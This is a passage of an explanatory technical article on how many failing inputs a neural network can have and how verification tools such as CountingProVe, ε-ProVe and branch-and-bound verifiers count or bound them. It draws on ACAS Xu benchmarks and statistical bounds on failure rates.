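| 16 bits | About 4.3 billion | About 54 million |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |

The weights are the same in every row. At 8 bits and above, about 1.3% of inputs fail, so the number of failing inputs depends mostly on how finely the computer divides the scale.

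An image classifier can have only finitely many defects because it has finitely many possible inputs, but there are too many inputs to test them all. MNIST, a standard research collection of handwritten digits, uses pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of grey. There are 256^784 such pictures, or about 10^1,888. A billion computers that each tested a billion pictures a second for a billion years would cover about 10^34 of them.

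### Failure regions in a ReLU network

An infinite set of failing inputs can still form a small number of regions, as the two wedges do. For ReLU networks, the number of regions is provably finite if the specification is simple enough.

Each unit in a ReLU network replaces negative sums with zero, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds them up, so a single linear formula gives its output. Each combination of on and off units accounts for at most one linear piece of the input space, so a network with n units has a finite number of pieces, at most 2^n.

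A network with few inputs and one hidden layer (a single layer of these units between input and output) has far fewer pieces than that. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, derive the maximum from a classic problem in geometry. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line. A new line that crosses m existing lines at different points consists of m + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one region in two. Three lines therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions. With n units and d inputs, the maximum is

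C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. For 50 units and 5 inputs, this gives

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

The specification may be a linear inequality, such as a requirement that the network's score for "stop" be higher than its score for "give way". Within one piece, both scores are linear formulas. The failing inputs in that piece satisfy the inequalities marking its edges and violate the required one. If the inputs have upper and lower limits, they form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat sides. The whole failing set is a finite union of these polytopes, and each polytope is connected, so there can't be more failure regions than polytopes. The network with 50 units and 5 inputs has at most 2,369,936 failure regions for one such requirement, and at most twice as many for two.

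These limits rise quickly for larger networks. If the same 50 units read a 28-by-28 image, there are more inputs than units, so all 2^50 combinations (about 10^15) can occur. Adding layers also raises the limit. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a formula by which 50 units in two layers of 25 can produce at least 213,768,750 pieces from five inputs, about 90 times the maximum for a single layer. Networks in practice probably stay far below such limits. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the number of pieces a straight line crosses in a network with random starting weights grows on average only in proportion to the number of units, and suggests that training does not change this much.

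Even the pieces are hard to count, partly because researchers disagree about what one piece is. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. They apply all six to a network with two inputs, x and y, and six hidden units. Its output is always 0, −x or −y, depending on the input:

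| What counts as one piece | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Each on-off combination that occurs | 7 |
| Each combination that covers an area and not just a line | 5 |
| Each convex area, using as few as possible | 4 |
| Each connected area with one formula (two definitions, which differ in how they treat borders) | 3 |
| All the areas with the same formula taken together | 3 |

The formula −y applies in an area with an inward corner, so a definition that requires convex pieces splits that area in two. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting the pieces exactly is intractable for large networks under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With two or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate is intractable in general.

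The number of connected failure regions does not depend on how anyone divides the pieces, but it can depend on a detail of the specification. The two wedges of the single-unit network meet at (0.75, 0.75), where a + b is exactly 1.5. The specification requires "yes" only above 1.5, so the network's "no" is correct there and the wedges are separate. If the specification also required "yes" at exactly 1.5, that point would fail too and join the wedges into one region.

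### Smooth units and text

Many networks use smooth units, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−t), and have no linear pieces. For these networks, the proof of finiteness comes from *tame geometry*. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) surveys this field for readers in machine learning. Tame geometry studies families of sets called *o-minimal structures*. Unions, complements and projections of sets in such a family also belong to it, and any member that lies on a line consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is *definable* if its graph belongs to the family.

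Combining definable functions from one family produces another definable function, so a network made of definable parts is itself definable. If the specification is also definable, the network has finitely many failure regions, because a definable set has finitely many connected parts. This general argument does not give their number. Nearly all common activation functions, including the logistic function, are definable. The sine function is an exception because it crosses zero infinitely often, but a network with sine units could have infinitely many failure regions only if its inputs were unbounded.

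Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) show in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* that the other standard components also qualify if the input length is fixed. These include the attention and normalisation layers of *transformers*, the design behind large language models. Networks that feed their results back into themselves qualify only up to a fixed number of steps.

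A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible texts is infinite only if they can have any length. It isn't clear what would count as a failure region in text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and could process the points between two tokens, but users can't type those points. Each failing text is therefore isolated from the others unless somebody decides which texts are neighbours, for example those that differ by one token, and the number of regions depends on that decision.

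### Dense like the rational numbers

Some early researchers of adversarial examples suspected that failures were scattered much more finely than this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that hard-to-see changes could mislead every network they studied on every image they tried. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made handwritten digits almost unreadable, yet about half of them still got the right label. So failures seemed to lie right beside every image, although random sampling hardly ever found them.

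Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failing inputs might be extremely improbable and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A set is *dense* if it has members arbitrarily close to every point. The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense on the number line, but a number picked at random from the line is practically never a fraction. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and does so correctly except on fractions, where it gives the opposite answer. It would pass any test on randomly chosen real numbers, even though there are failures arbitrarily close to each of them. (On a computer it would always be wrong, since every number a computer stores in the usual way is a fraction.) The obvious objection is that there's no reason for a network to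 learn such a strange rule.

A ReLU network cannot learn a pattern of errors that comes arbitrarily close to every point of an area without filling almost all of it. Very close to a correctly labelled image, the right label stays the same, so the failing inputs there form a finite number of polytopes. If finitely many polytopes come arbitrarily close to every point of an area, they fill it, so the network would be wrong almost everywhere in that area. Smooth networks with definable parts can't learn such a pattern either. Bareilles and colleagues explain that a definable set on a line has only finitely many points if its total length is zero. The fractions are therefore not definable, because their total length is zero but there are infinitely many of them.

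Experiments also contradicted the idea that failures occur only at very precise locations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed an image of a digit step by step in a direction that misleads the network and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. They also pointed out that different networks often fail on the same adversarial examples, which would be surprising if failures were that isolated. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the adversarial examples shared by two digit classifiers extend in about 25 independent directions.

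Later explanations assume large regions. For instance, *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that failures close to ordinary inputs result naturally from dividing a very high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. The 2013 observation has held up better than its original explanation. Many ordinary images do have a failure close by, but a small gap separates the two.

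### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

A finite number of regions, or of bugs in a program, may still be far too many to find. Mozilla wrote in April 2026 that "The defects are finite", which is trivially true in one sense, because Firefox has a finite amount of source code and so a limited number of parts that could be faulty. In the same sentence, Mozilla made the more interesting claim that people will soon be able to find all the defects.

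Mozilla bases its argument on Firefox's design. Its developers built the browser out of modules so that they could reason about whether it works correctly, which makes it "complex, but not arbitrarily complex". Claude Mythos Preview could find every kind of vulnerability that human experts can find, and an elite researcher could have found every vulnerability it had found. If human understanding also limits how obscure a bug can be, and a machine can now search up to that limit cheaply, the supply of bugs should eventually run out.

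The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it would not include bugs too obscure for both people and the model to find. The computer scientist David Parnas had also questioned the faith in modules in 1985, the year he resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for its planned missile defence system. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he agrees that small modules help, since a person can analyse each one completely, but argues that their interactions produce more conditions than a human mind can grasp.

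One bug that Mozilla published fits Parnas's description. It had been in the code for the HTML element `<legend>` for 15 years, and triggering it required carefully combining unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. However, the 2026 search found it, and Parnas was writing about what people could do without such help.

New code also complicates the question, because a program that changes every few weeks can acquire defects while its engineers remove old ones. Some statistical models of software failures therefore assume a finite total, and others an infinite one. Mozilla plans to scan each patch as it arrives. In a footnote to the April announcement, it calls human-comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain" and warns that AI-written code could outgrow human comprehension, so that bugs become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

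A trained network has a finite number of parts, but it does not meet Mozilla's other conditions. Nobody designed its weights for a person to reason about, so the situation the footnote warns about is normal for a network. An expert can recognise many of its wrong answers but usually can't predict them by reading the weights. Failures are often easy to find, as they now are in Firefox, but the argument also depends on repairs removing defects and introducing few new ones. Further training doesn't guarantee either.

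In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier while continually generating new adversarial examples against its current weights and adding them to the training. The error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the classifier's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. The same attack still caused errors after training, and a stronger one might have caused more.

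### How far one test reaches

Networks do seem to have one advantage over programs. Parnas explains that engineers trust *analogue* systems, such as many electrical circuits, because continuous functions describe them. A small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output, so such a system "can contain no hidden surprises". Engineers can therefore learn something about nearby inputs from one successful test. Software lacks this property. Firefox's table layout bug appeared only above 65,535 rows, so a successful test with exactly 65,535 rows could not show whether a table with one more would work. A digital system with few states doesn't need continuity because engineers can test them all, but software has far too many.

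The scores that a ReLU network computes are continuous functions of its input, but a small change to the input can still change the label, for two reasons. The label changes abruptly when one score overtakes another, and tiny changes to an image's many pixels can add up to a large change in the scores. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrate the second effect with a single weighted sum. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by εmn.

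A made-up classifier shows what remains of the advantage. It multiplies each of the 784 pixel values in an image of a digit, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and answers "yes" if the sum of the results exceeds a threshold. For one test image, the sum is 0.5 above the threshold, and "yes" is correct.

| Change to every pixel | Effect on the sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One grey level, in the worst direction | −0.31 | Still "yes" |
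| Two grey levels, in the worst direction | −0.61 | "No" |
| Two grey levels, up or down at random | Typically about 0.02 either way | Still "yes" |

Random changes to an input mostly cancel out, so ordinary noise seldom reveals a failure that an attacker can find easily. Real networks can be sensitive to tiny deliberate changes. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave a photograph a different label after Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

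If every pixel can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the test of the made-up classifier still covers 3^784 images, about 10^374. The classifier is right on all of them as long as none should have a different label. But covering all 10^1,888 possible images this way would take at least 10^1,514 tests.

Parnas adds the condition that the parts of the system must stay within their normal operating range, which analogue engineers can usually ensure and network developers cannot. For a digit classifier, that range would be something like pictures of digits, but nothing in the network restricts its inputs to such pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to one such classifier, it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98.35% of them.

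All these numbers depend on how many inputs the network has. With only five inputs, each limited to a known range, an algorithm can work through the network's linear pieces instead of testing single points. If the network is small enough, the algorithm can list every failure region.

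## Enumerating the failing inputs of a small network

An algorithm that lists a network's failures can build on formal verification software, which answers a simpler yes-or-no question. The user supplies a network and two conditions. The *precondition* specifies which inputs to consider, for example all pairs of numbers from 0 to 1. The *postcondition* describes outputs, usually the unacceptable ones. The verifier then determines whether any input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. It either returns such an input, called a *counterexample*, or proves that none exists.

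*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that has two inputs and should never output a negative number. For the inputs 1 and 0, its two hidden units compute the sums 5 and −1. The −1 becomes 0, and the network outputs −5. This counterexample proves that the network can break the rule, but it doesn't help someone choose between two faulty networks, because one may fail on a small part of the input space and the other on almost all of it.

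The counting version of the problem is to find how many inputs meet both conditions. Dividing this number by the number of inputs that meet the precondition gives the *violation rate*. This rate weights every input equally, so it is not the rate at which users would see failures.

### Splitting boxes

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues starts with a box that contains every input allowed by the precondition. It then follows these steps:

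1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a failing input. If it doesn't, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, ask whether the box contains a safe input. If it doesn't, every input in the box fails, so add them all to the count.
3. If the box contains both kinds, cut it in half and repeat the steps for each half.

For the tiny network, the researchers let each input take the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, which gives 10,201 points. They count 8,951 failing points, a violation rate of 87.7%. These splits reproduce their total:

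| First input | Second input | Points | Contents | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 10,201 | Both kinds | Split the first input |
| 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 5,151 | Only failing | Add 5,151 |
| 0 to 0.49 | 0 to 1 | 5,050 | Both kinds | Split the second input |
| 0 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 1 | 2,550 | Only failing | Add 2,550 |
| 0 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 2,500 | Both kinds | Split the first input |
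| 0.25 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 1,250 | Only failing | Add 1,250 |
| 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.49 | 1,250 | Only safe | Add nothing |

The algorithm needs 13 verifier calls here, compared with 10,201 runs of the network to test every point. It always finishes on a grid, since a box with a single point can't contain both failing and passing inputs.

As with the two wedges of the single-unit network, a finer grid multiplies the failing points but hardly changes the violation rate. Suppose the safe inputs are those with a first input below 0.25 and a second input below 0.5, which fits the splits above:

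| Grid step | Points | Failing points | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 106 | 87.6% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 8,951 | 87.7% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 877,001 | 87.5% |
| Continuous inputs | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | 87.5% |

Making a grid ten times finer multiplies the number of points by about 100 for a network with two inputs and by about 100,000 for a network with five.

### Why exact counting is slow

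Even deciding whether a network has any failing inputs is *NP-complete*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the failing inputs is *#P-complete*. Problems in this class involve counting solutions, and a fast method for one #P-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

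Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not C" as 1 − C. It can compute a clause with three parts p, q and r as

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)).

If all three parts are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the sum is at least 1, so the maximum is 0 and y = 1. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so the total is n only if every clause is true. If the specification forbids the output n, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one failing input. Anyone who could quickly count the failing inputs of every network could therefore quickly count the solutions of every such puzzle.

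This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier. However, experiments by Marzari and colleagues suggest that exact counting is slow even for small networks. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each. For three networks with two inputs, exact counting took 196, 210 and 234 minutes. For networks of the same kind with five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

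### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, a randomised method from the same researchers, counts exactly in only one small box and scales the result up to the whole input space. In the grid example, suppose someone cuts the first input's range in the middle and flips a coin to choose a half. The left half contains 3,800 failing points and the right half 5,151. Doubling the chosen half's count gives an estimate of either 7,600 or 10,302. Both are wrong, and the larger exceeds the number of points on the grid, but their average is 8,951, the true count.

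The average comes out right wherever the cut is, because each failing point has a 50% chance of staying in. A better cut only brings the two estimates closer together. CountingProVe therefore draws a large random sample of failing points and cuts at their median, so that each side has about as many failures. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it estimates the violation rate as

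2^(s−β) × (violation rate in the final box) × (final box's share of the original volume).

The factor 2^s makes up for the discarded halves. The number β is a safety margin that lowers every estimate a little, so that the average estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative has a chance of at most 2^(−β) of exceeding 2^β times its average, so a single estimate is too high with at most that probability. CountingProVe makes t independent estimates and keeps the lowest. The lowest is too high only if all of them are, so it is a correct lower bound with a probability of at least

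1 − 2^(−βt).

The researchers use β = 0.02 and t = 350. One estimate alone guarantees almost nothing, since 2^(−0.02) is about 0.986. With 350 estimates, the chance of an error falls to at most 2^(−7), or 0.8%. To get an upper bound, the method counts safe inputs in the same way and subtracts the result from 100%. (Each bound carries its own 0.8% risk, so both hold with a probability of at least about 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% in the paper.)

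The choice of β affects the width of the interval even when the confidence stays the same. For one network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, these settings gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and t = 5, the guarantee was about as strong and the run took 32 seconds, but the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%. A margin of 1.5 cuts the average estimate to about 35% of the true value, so the interval is reliable but too wide to be of much use.

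For the five-input networks that the exact method had failed to solve, CountingProVe took about two hours and produced intervals between 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points wide. It still depends on an exact count in its last step. According to *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023), other approximate methods give slightly less precise bounds but are orders of magnitude faster.

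### Violations in ACAS Xu

Researchers often test such methods on ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for many situations and stored them in a two-gigabyte table. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes each network as having 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five inputs for the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep going), a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system recommends the action with the lowest score.

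Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017), an early verifier for ReLU networks, introduced the benchmark. One of its rules, property φ2, covers encounters in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives limits under which the network's own aircraft flies at least 19 times as fast as the other one. In these encounters, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score, because the action with the highest score is the least recommended. A network that violates φ2 advises a needless turn. But a network that gives "clear of conflict" the second-highest score also advises a needless turn without violating φ2, so a count of violations omits some bad advice.

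Marzari and colleagues report that property φ2 fails in 34 of the 45 networks. Their list includes network 3.3, although their yes-or-no check found no violation in it. The total may still be right, since *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) also gives 34.

Exact counting didn't finish within 24 hours for any network on the list. CountingProVe took about four hours for each:

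| Network | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.35% and 5.22% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% and 4.21% |
| 2.9 | 0.18% and 2.77% |
| 3.3 | 0% and 2.54% |

A lower bound above zero shows, at the stated confidence, that violations exist. The interval for network 3.3 includes both zero and millions of violations, but the yes-or-no check proved in 74 seconds that there are none. The intervals for networks 2.7 and 2.9 overlap, so an engineer can't be sure from these figures which network violates φ2 less often.

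Marzari and colleagues also convert the lower bound for network 2.7 into a number of points. They write that the network has at least 23,547 violations on a grid with three decimal digits. That is 2.35% of 1,001 × 1,001, the size of such a grid for two inputs, but network 2.7 has five inputs. If each input took 1,001 values, the lower bound would be about 23.6 trillion failing points.

Random sampling works better than CountingProVe if only the violation rate matters. According to figures in a later paper from the same group, sampling one million inputs took half a second and gave a violation rate of 2.65% for network 2.7. For a sample of that size, a standard statistical bound gives a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage points at 99% confidence. The same method gives 0.3% for network 2.9, a clearly lower rate. However, random sampling can't prove that a network has no violations,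 and it doesn't give the boundaries of the regions where a network fails.

### Points, boxes and regions

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a method for listing those areas. It also splits boxes, but it tests 3,500 random inputs per box instead of using the verifier. If all of them are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all of them fail, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, up to a set limit. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of each box on the safe list is safe.

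ε-ProVe is much faster than exact counting. It needed less than half a second for the same three two-input networks that had taken more than three hours each with exact counting. The researchers then checked all 252 safe boxes of one network with an exact method. Two of the boxes contained failing inputs, which made up less than 0.05% of each.

The "regions" in the paper's title are boxes, and their number depends largely on how the method cuts up the input space. Marzari and colleagues tried five cutting rules on one network with two inputs. The number of safe boxes ranged from 355 to 2,319, while the share of safe inputs stayed between 78.5% and 79.0%.

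The number of unsafe boxes is just as arbitrary, because it depends on where the algorithm cuts the inputs. In the grid example, the algorithm found three boxes. If it had first cut the first input at 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would have needed only two, one with 7,676 failing points to the right of the cut and one with 1,275 at the top left, for the same total of 8,951. In both versions, the boxes touch and form a single L-shaped failure region.

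Boxes also fit sloping edges badly. If the inputs are continuous, no finite number of boxes can exactly fill the single-unit network's two wedges, which have sloping sides. On a grid, the algorithm finishes only because it eventually reaches single points. Going from 8 to 16 bits per input still leaves two wedges but multiplies the failing points by about 65,000. The number of boxes grows only by a factor of about 256, because most of the small boxes lie along the edges.

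An engineer with a complete list of unsafe boxes can count the regions by linking every pair of boxes that touch and then counting the linked groups. An incomplete list may not be enough. Suppose a small undecided box lies between two unsafe ones. If a narrow strip of failing inputs runs through it and connects them, there is one region, and if not, there are two. The undecided box could also contain several tiny regions of its own. These possibilities barely affect the violation rate, but they can change the number of regions by any amount.

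Dividing the input space by the network's linear pieces gives another count. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) calculates exactly which outputs the ACAS Xu networks can produce for the inputs that φ2 covers. For network 2.7, this took about 18 hours and produced 679,523 separate sets of outputs. Network 3.3, which never violates φ2, still had 341,669. The number of sets reflects how complicated the network's function is, whether or not the network fails.

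For network 2.7 and property φ2, the available figures are:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples from a yes-or-no check | 1, after about 8 seconds |
| Failing points with 1,001 values per input | At least 23.6 trillion |
| Violation rate | Between 2.35% and 5.22% |
| Boxes listed as safe by ε-ProVe | 2,165 |
| Sets of outputs in the exact analysis | 679,523 |
| Connected failure regions | Not reported |

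The last row would come closest to a list of separate defects, at least if each failure region counts as one defect. None of the methods above was designed to produce it.

### Rounding the inputs

Exact counting becomes easy if the network can receive only a moderate number of different inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, achieve this by adding a layer that rounds every input to the nearest entry in the original table of manoeuvres. They couldn't get the training data for the official ACAS Xu networks, so they trained two networks of their own on a similar public table. Each had to handle 32 distances, 41 directions to the other aircraft, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft:

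32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 inputs.

A single processor core ran the smaller network on all the inputs in 0.384 seconds and the larger one in 0.866 seconds. After that, the engineers can check any number of rules by looking through the results. One rule, φ9, applies to only 60 of the inputs, and checking it took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one.

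The method also accounts for rounding errors, because an engineer can test all 860,672 inputs on the device that will fly. Many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, so they do not account for these errors.

Here the table can serve as an oracle for every input. The smaller network recommended the same action as the table in 96.87% of cases and the larger one in 98.54%, which leaves about 26,900 and 12,600 failing inputs respectively. These counts include every recommendation that is wrong by the table's standard, and such complete counts are rare for trained networks.

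However, all situations that round to the same table entry get the same advice, so if the right action changes partway between two entries, some aircraft get the wrong advice. The count leaves out those errors because it covers only the table entries. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which the nearest table entry gave effective advice. The approach also works only with few inputs.

### Slices and preimages

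Another option is to examine only part of the input space, but exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur began with straight lines in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Along a line, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at most once. Between switching points, the layer's outputs also move along a straight line, so the algorithm can find the next layer's switching points in the same way. After the last layer, it has divided the line into segments, and the whole network follows a single linear formula on each segment. The exact points where the output becomes unacceptable are then easy to calculate.

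Their tool *SyReNN* (2021) extends this to two-dimensional slices, where the pieces are polygons instead of line segments. An engineer could fix three of the five ACAS Xu inputs and get an exact map of the failures as the other two vary. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose two dimensions because the calculation stays exact and reasonably fast there.

A slice can show more or fewer failure regions than the whole network has, though. A flat cut through a ring may show two separate discs, although the ring is one connected object, and a slice may miss other regions. The count is exact for the slice but is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the whole network.

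One can also work backwards from the unacceptable outputs. The failing inputs are the *preimage* of these outputs, meaning all the inputs that lead to them. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) approximates a preimage with polytopes. The method replaces the network with linear bounds and uses them to construct a polytope that lies inside the preimage. It adjusts the bounds to make the polytope as large as possible, then splits the input space and repeats the process in each part.

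Polytopes suit ReLU networks better than boxes do because they can have sloping sides. Two triangles would cover the wedges of the single-unit network. Every input in the polytopes has the chosen kind of output, so their combined volume gives a guaranteed minimum for the violation rate. *PREMAP* (2024) develops the approach further and includes conditions under which the polytopes cover the preimage exactly. As with boxes, the number of polytopes depends on how the method splits the space, and one failure region can contain several of them.

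### What is feasible in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster at answering the yes-or-no question. The full ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 such questions, which originally took anywhere from seconds to days to verify. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the fastest tool settled many of them in one or two seconds. The leading approach, *branch and bound*, calculates rough limits on the network's output and splits the problem only where those limits are too loose to decide the answer. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art, and notes that methods which translate a whole network into exact equations can't handle large networks.

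Researchers have since applied branch and bound to failure rates as well. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes that are provably safe, provably unsafe or undecided. The method always splits the undecided box with the highest probability, and uses test runs to place the cuts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The proven boxes give lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe output.

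On nine ACAS Xu networks, this took between 47 and 386 seconds and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. These results aren't directly comparable with CountingProVe's, because Li and colleagues assume inputs that follow a bell curve and describe φ2 differently, as a rule that "clear of conflict" must not get the *lowest* score.

The undecided part is small in absolute terms but can be much larger than the part known to fail. For network 2.9, the probability of an unsafe output is between 0.006% and 4.6%. The method did worse on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs but only 100 hidden units, leaving 65% undecided in the worst of four tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inputs remains a problem in the worst case.

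Networks with many inputs need a different kind of split. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) divides the problem by whether a hidden unit is on or off, instead of cutting the range of an input. This lets it handle image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, but for a much narrower question. It takes one correctly classified image, adds slight random noise, and checks whether the network still classifies it correctly with at least 95% probability. In practice, it estimates the probabilities by sampling, usually with more than 99.99% confidence in the final answer.

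| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count (Marzari and colleagues) | 2 inputs, 64 hidden units | 3.3 to 3.9 hours |
| Exact count (Marzari and colleagues) | 5 inputs, 64 hidden units | No answer in 24 hours |
| Limits on the probability of failure (Li and colleagues) | 5 inputs, 300 hidden units | 47 to 386 seconds, 1.5% to 7.6% undecided |
| Limits on the probability of failure (Li and colleagues) | 9 inputs, 100 hidden units | 13 to 34 seconds, 8% to 65% undecided |
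| 95% question near one image (Wang and Tsiotras) | 784 inputs, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | All questions answered within 2 minutes each |
| 95% question near one image (Wang and Tsiotras) | 784 inputs, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 57% answered within 2 minutes each |

Splitting the input space sometimes works better than splitting by units. On the ACAS Xu networks, an older method that splits the input space answered 92% of the questions within the time limit, while the best version of the new method answered 48%. These networks have only five inputs but 300 hidden units, so dividing the input space is more efficient.

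Researchers can map a network's failures across a whole input range, even approximately, only if it has about five to ten inputs and a few hundred units. For an image classifier with 10,000 units, they can often determine whether the network is reliable on slightly noisy versions of one particular image. A network judged reliable may still fail on up to 5% of those versions, and the result doesn't apply to any other image.

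## Measuring a failure rate and reading what it says

An engineer who can't list a network's failing inputs can still estimate how often it fails. The procedure is the one that pollsters and factory inspectors use:

1. Fix the input distribution, meaning the rule for drawing test inputs.
2. Fix the oracle that will judge the outputs.
3. Draw n inputs independently, run the network on each, and count the failures, k.
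4. Report k/n, together with a limit on how much higher the true rate could be.

The number of tests needed to measure a failure rate depends on the precision the engineer wants, not on the size of the network. A thousand tests are as informative about a language model with billions of weights as about a single unit.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose all n tests pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

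(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This shortcut is known as the rule of three, and it is accurate except for very small samples:

| Tests, all passed | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If the true failure rate were above the upper limit, fewer than one in twenty sets of tests of this size would have no failures. The limit is not an estimate of the rate, because a thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of 0.2%, one in a trillion, or zero.

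When some tests fail, the binomial distribution still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, about 4.7/n after one failure in n tests and 10.5/n after five. Ten failures in 10,000 tests suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%.

These limits hold only if the tests are independent. A thousand video frames of one stop sign are closer to one test than to a thousand. The limits also fail if the engineer retrains the network until it passes the same thousand inputs, because the network has then been fitted to those inputs and must be tested on new ones. An unreliable oracle can also greatly inflate the measured failure rate. If a network fails once in 1,000 inputs and the oracle wrongly rejects 1% of the correct outputs, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. Wrong labels in a test set have the same effect.

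### Who chooses the inputs

The single-unit network with weights of 1.8 and 2.2 shows how much depends on the input distribution. The weights and the two wedges of failing inputs are the same in every row:

| Source of the inputs | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every pair of numbers from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1.3% |
| Users whose inputs are both below 0.5 | 0% |
| Users whose first input is between 0.4 and 0.6 and whose second is between 0.9 and 1, evenly spread | 22% |
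| An attacker who can shift each number in a random pair by up to 0.01 | 3.3% |
| An attacker who can enter any pair | 100% |

The top row is the violation rate, which Marzari and colleagues also read as the probability of a failure on a uniformly drawn input.

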